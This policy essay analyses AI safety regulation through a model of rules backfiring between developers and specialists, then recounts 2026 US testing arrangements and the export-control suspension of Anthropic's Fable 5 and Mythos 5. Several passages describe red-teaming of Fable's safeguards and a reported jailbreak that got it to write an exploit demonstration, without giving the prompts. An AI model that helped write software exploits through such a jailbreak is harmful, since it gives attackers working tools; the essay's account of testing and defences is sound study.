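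Without regulation, a company that adds *x* to the product's safety gets 0.5*x* in revenue from its own contribution and pays *x*², so its best choice is to add 0.25. The product's safety is then 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires Rowan's finished product to have a safety of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds this minimum. But if Alder adds no safety, Rowan must provide the whole 0.4 to stay in business. Alder then gets 0.2 in revenue at no cost, more than its old profit of 0.1875. So Alder stops investing in safety, Rowan does only what the rule requires, and the product's safety falls to 0.4.

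| Rule | Alder adds | Rowan adds | Final safety | Alder's profit from safety | Rowan's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| At least 0.4 from Rowan's product | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| At least 0.6 from Rowan's product | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.06 |
| At least 0.5 from Alder and 1 from Rowan's product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

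In this example, the rule backfires if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, Alder does better by continuing as before, and above it the rule forces safety up. Rowan loses money on safety in the third case but stays in the market because it also earns from the product's performance, which the model treats separately.

The last row is more hopeful. With suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. The companies needed regulation to make their promises to invest believable, because Rowan would otherwise have gained by breaking its promise once Alder had paid for its share.

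Laufer and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, at least one rule backfires, provided both companies would have invested in safety and performance anyway. They also find examples of backfiring when the companies can negotiate how to split the revenue. A rule that applies only to the developer never backfires in their model.

Some of the model's assumptions favour regulation. It assumes that companies always comply and that a specialist can only add safety, whereas in practice adapting an AI model can remove some of its safeguards. It also has only one general developer, so it leaves out the race between rivals. The model suggests that regulation could backfire if it covers only hospitals, banks and other users of AI and leaves developers alone. It doesn't predict this for the laws in California, New York and the European Union, which all place their main frontier duties on the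 developer.

### Testing by agreement

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test frontier models before release, but only with developers' consent. President Trump kept that arrangement in an executive order he signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order rules out using that framework to require a licence to release models.

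The time allowed for testing had been negotiated. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reported that the earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. One of GPT-4's testers said that some of its dangerous abilities came to light only after two months, which would have been within the original limit but well outside the new one.

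The order covers models that the director of the National Security Agency judges powerful enough, based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. This is one of the few thresholds that developers don't set. Because the test is secret, it is harder to train a model for, which reduces the risk that developers will optimize for the test instead of for safety. But outsiders can't check whether officials apply it equally to every company. The accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September is also voluntary, so the government still depends on their cooperation.

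Anthropic cooperated with government testers before launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the American government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, and that none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved Fable's release.

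### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable to the public and the less filtered Mythos only to selected defenders. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented.

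Lutnick's letter led Anthropic to suspend both models for all users worldwide. The letter did not require the company to cut off American users, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos, the more dangerous version, to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the restrictions on Fable, according to Fortune (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the recipients were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Restoring the more dangerous version first makes sense if officials worried mainly about who could use the model. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude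 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day.

### Why the Commerce Department acted

The official reason, Lutnick wrote, was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observed that he didn't explain which military uses the models made possible, and that he restricted every foreign national. A British citizen living in Ohio, for example, needed a licence unless they were a permanent resident.

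Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found prompts that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so its motives would be hard to judge even if the Journal's report is right.

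At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's involvement, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He added that such evaluations were the job of CAISI, the government's AI testing body. But Anthropic says CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI may have changed its assessment, or officials may have acted on a different one. The government has not published an assessment that would show which happened.

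Some people suspected a political motive because the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic and had singled out its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reported this as speculation and said that Commerce could end it by explaining the threat. The quick settlement is some evidence that the administration wasn't trying to punish the company, though brief pressure can still achieve its purpose.

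The documents show that Lutnick's order led to the suspension and that he gave foreign military use as his reason. The Amazon report probably prompted him, since Anthropic's account and the report's timing both suggest this, but no official document confirms it.

### What the order changed

Anthropic made Fable's safeguards stricter in one respect by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags legitimate programming requests more often, and those requests then go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

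The restrictions probably improved safety only slightly. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration, so an attacker could have used one of them instead. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

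Suppose 10 of every million requests to a model use a dangerous technique. A classifier that catches 99 percent of them, but also flags 1 percent of legitimate requests, would interrupt about 10,000 legitimate requests to stop about 10 dangerous ones. That may be worthwhile if each dangerous request could lead to a catastrophe, but not if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale for jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate each technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. If officials used such a scale, companies would know in advance what might lead officials to stop a release. Lutnick's order included no such guidance.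 Anthropic argued that recalling models over every narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

The order had a larger effect on Anthropic's relations with the government. The company promised earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. Much of this built on existing cooperation. Bove noted that Anthropic had another reason to improve relations, since hostility from the administration could have endangered its stock market listing. Kessler told Congress that other companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't use the voluntary framework. Developers that want to avoid those tools may no longer feel free to refuse the framework.

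This kind of pressure can get a company to cooperate quickly, but it is a poor basis for a stable testing system. If Reuters' source was right, Anthropic submitted its model, got approval, and then lost the right to sell it to foreigners within days. Another developer might conclude that passing a government test offers little protection, or that it is dangerous to pass on a partner's report of a minor flaw.

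It is also unclear whether the order was legal. Export rules cover the release of technology, such as source code or a model's weights, but a Fable user only sends a question and receives an answer. Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call that a release, and notes that the rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so a judge may never decide whether the order was legal.

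### When governments want fewer restrictions

In February the administration punished Anthropic for having too many limits, four months before it restricted Fable because Fable's safeguards might fail. The Defence Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept the restrictions and was still fighting the government in court when it listed its shares in November.

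The two demands are compatible for a government that wants foreigners to have less access to a powerful model and its own forces to have more. But for a developer, they can make adopting a restriction as dangerous as lacking one. State law does little to help the developer, because California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If the Pentagon can buy a comparable model from a company with fewer limits, Anthropic also loses the sale by refusing, and may not prevent the use.

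In December 2025 Trump also signed an order on overriding state AI laws, which Lathrop GPM describes as related to the order he signed in June. If the federal government overrode the laws in California and New York without replacing them, American developers would lose their main legal duties to publish frameworks and report incidents.

The Trump administration's dislike of regulation had already made it harder to control Fable lawfully. President Biden's officials had written a rule that would, among other things, have created an export category for model weights. Trump's Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, saying it would have stifled innovation. When the department wanted to restrict Fable thirteen months later, it had no export category that fitted and relied on a private letter to one company.
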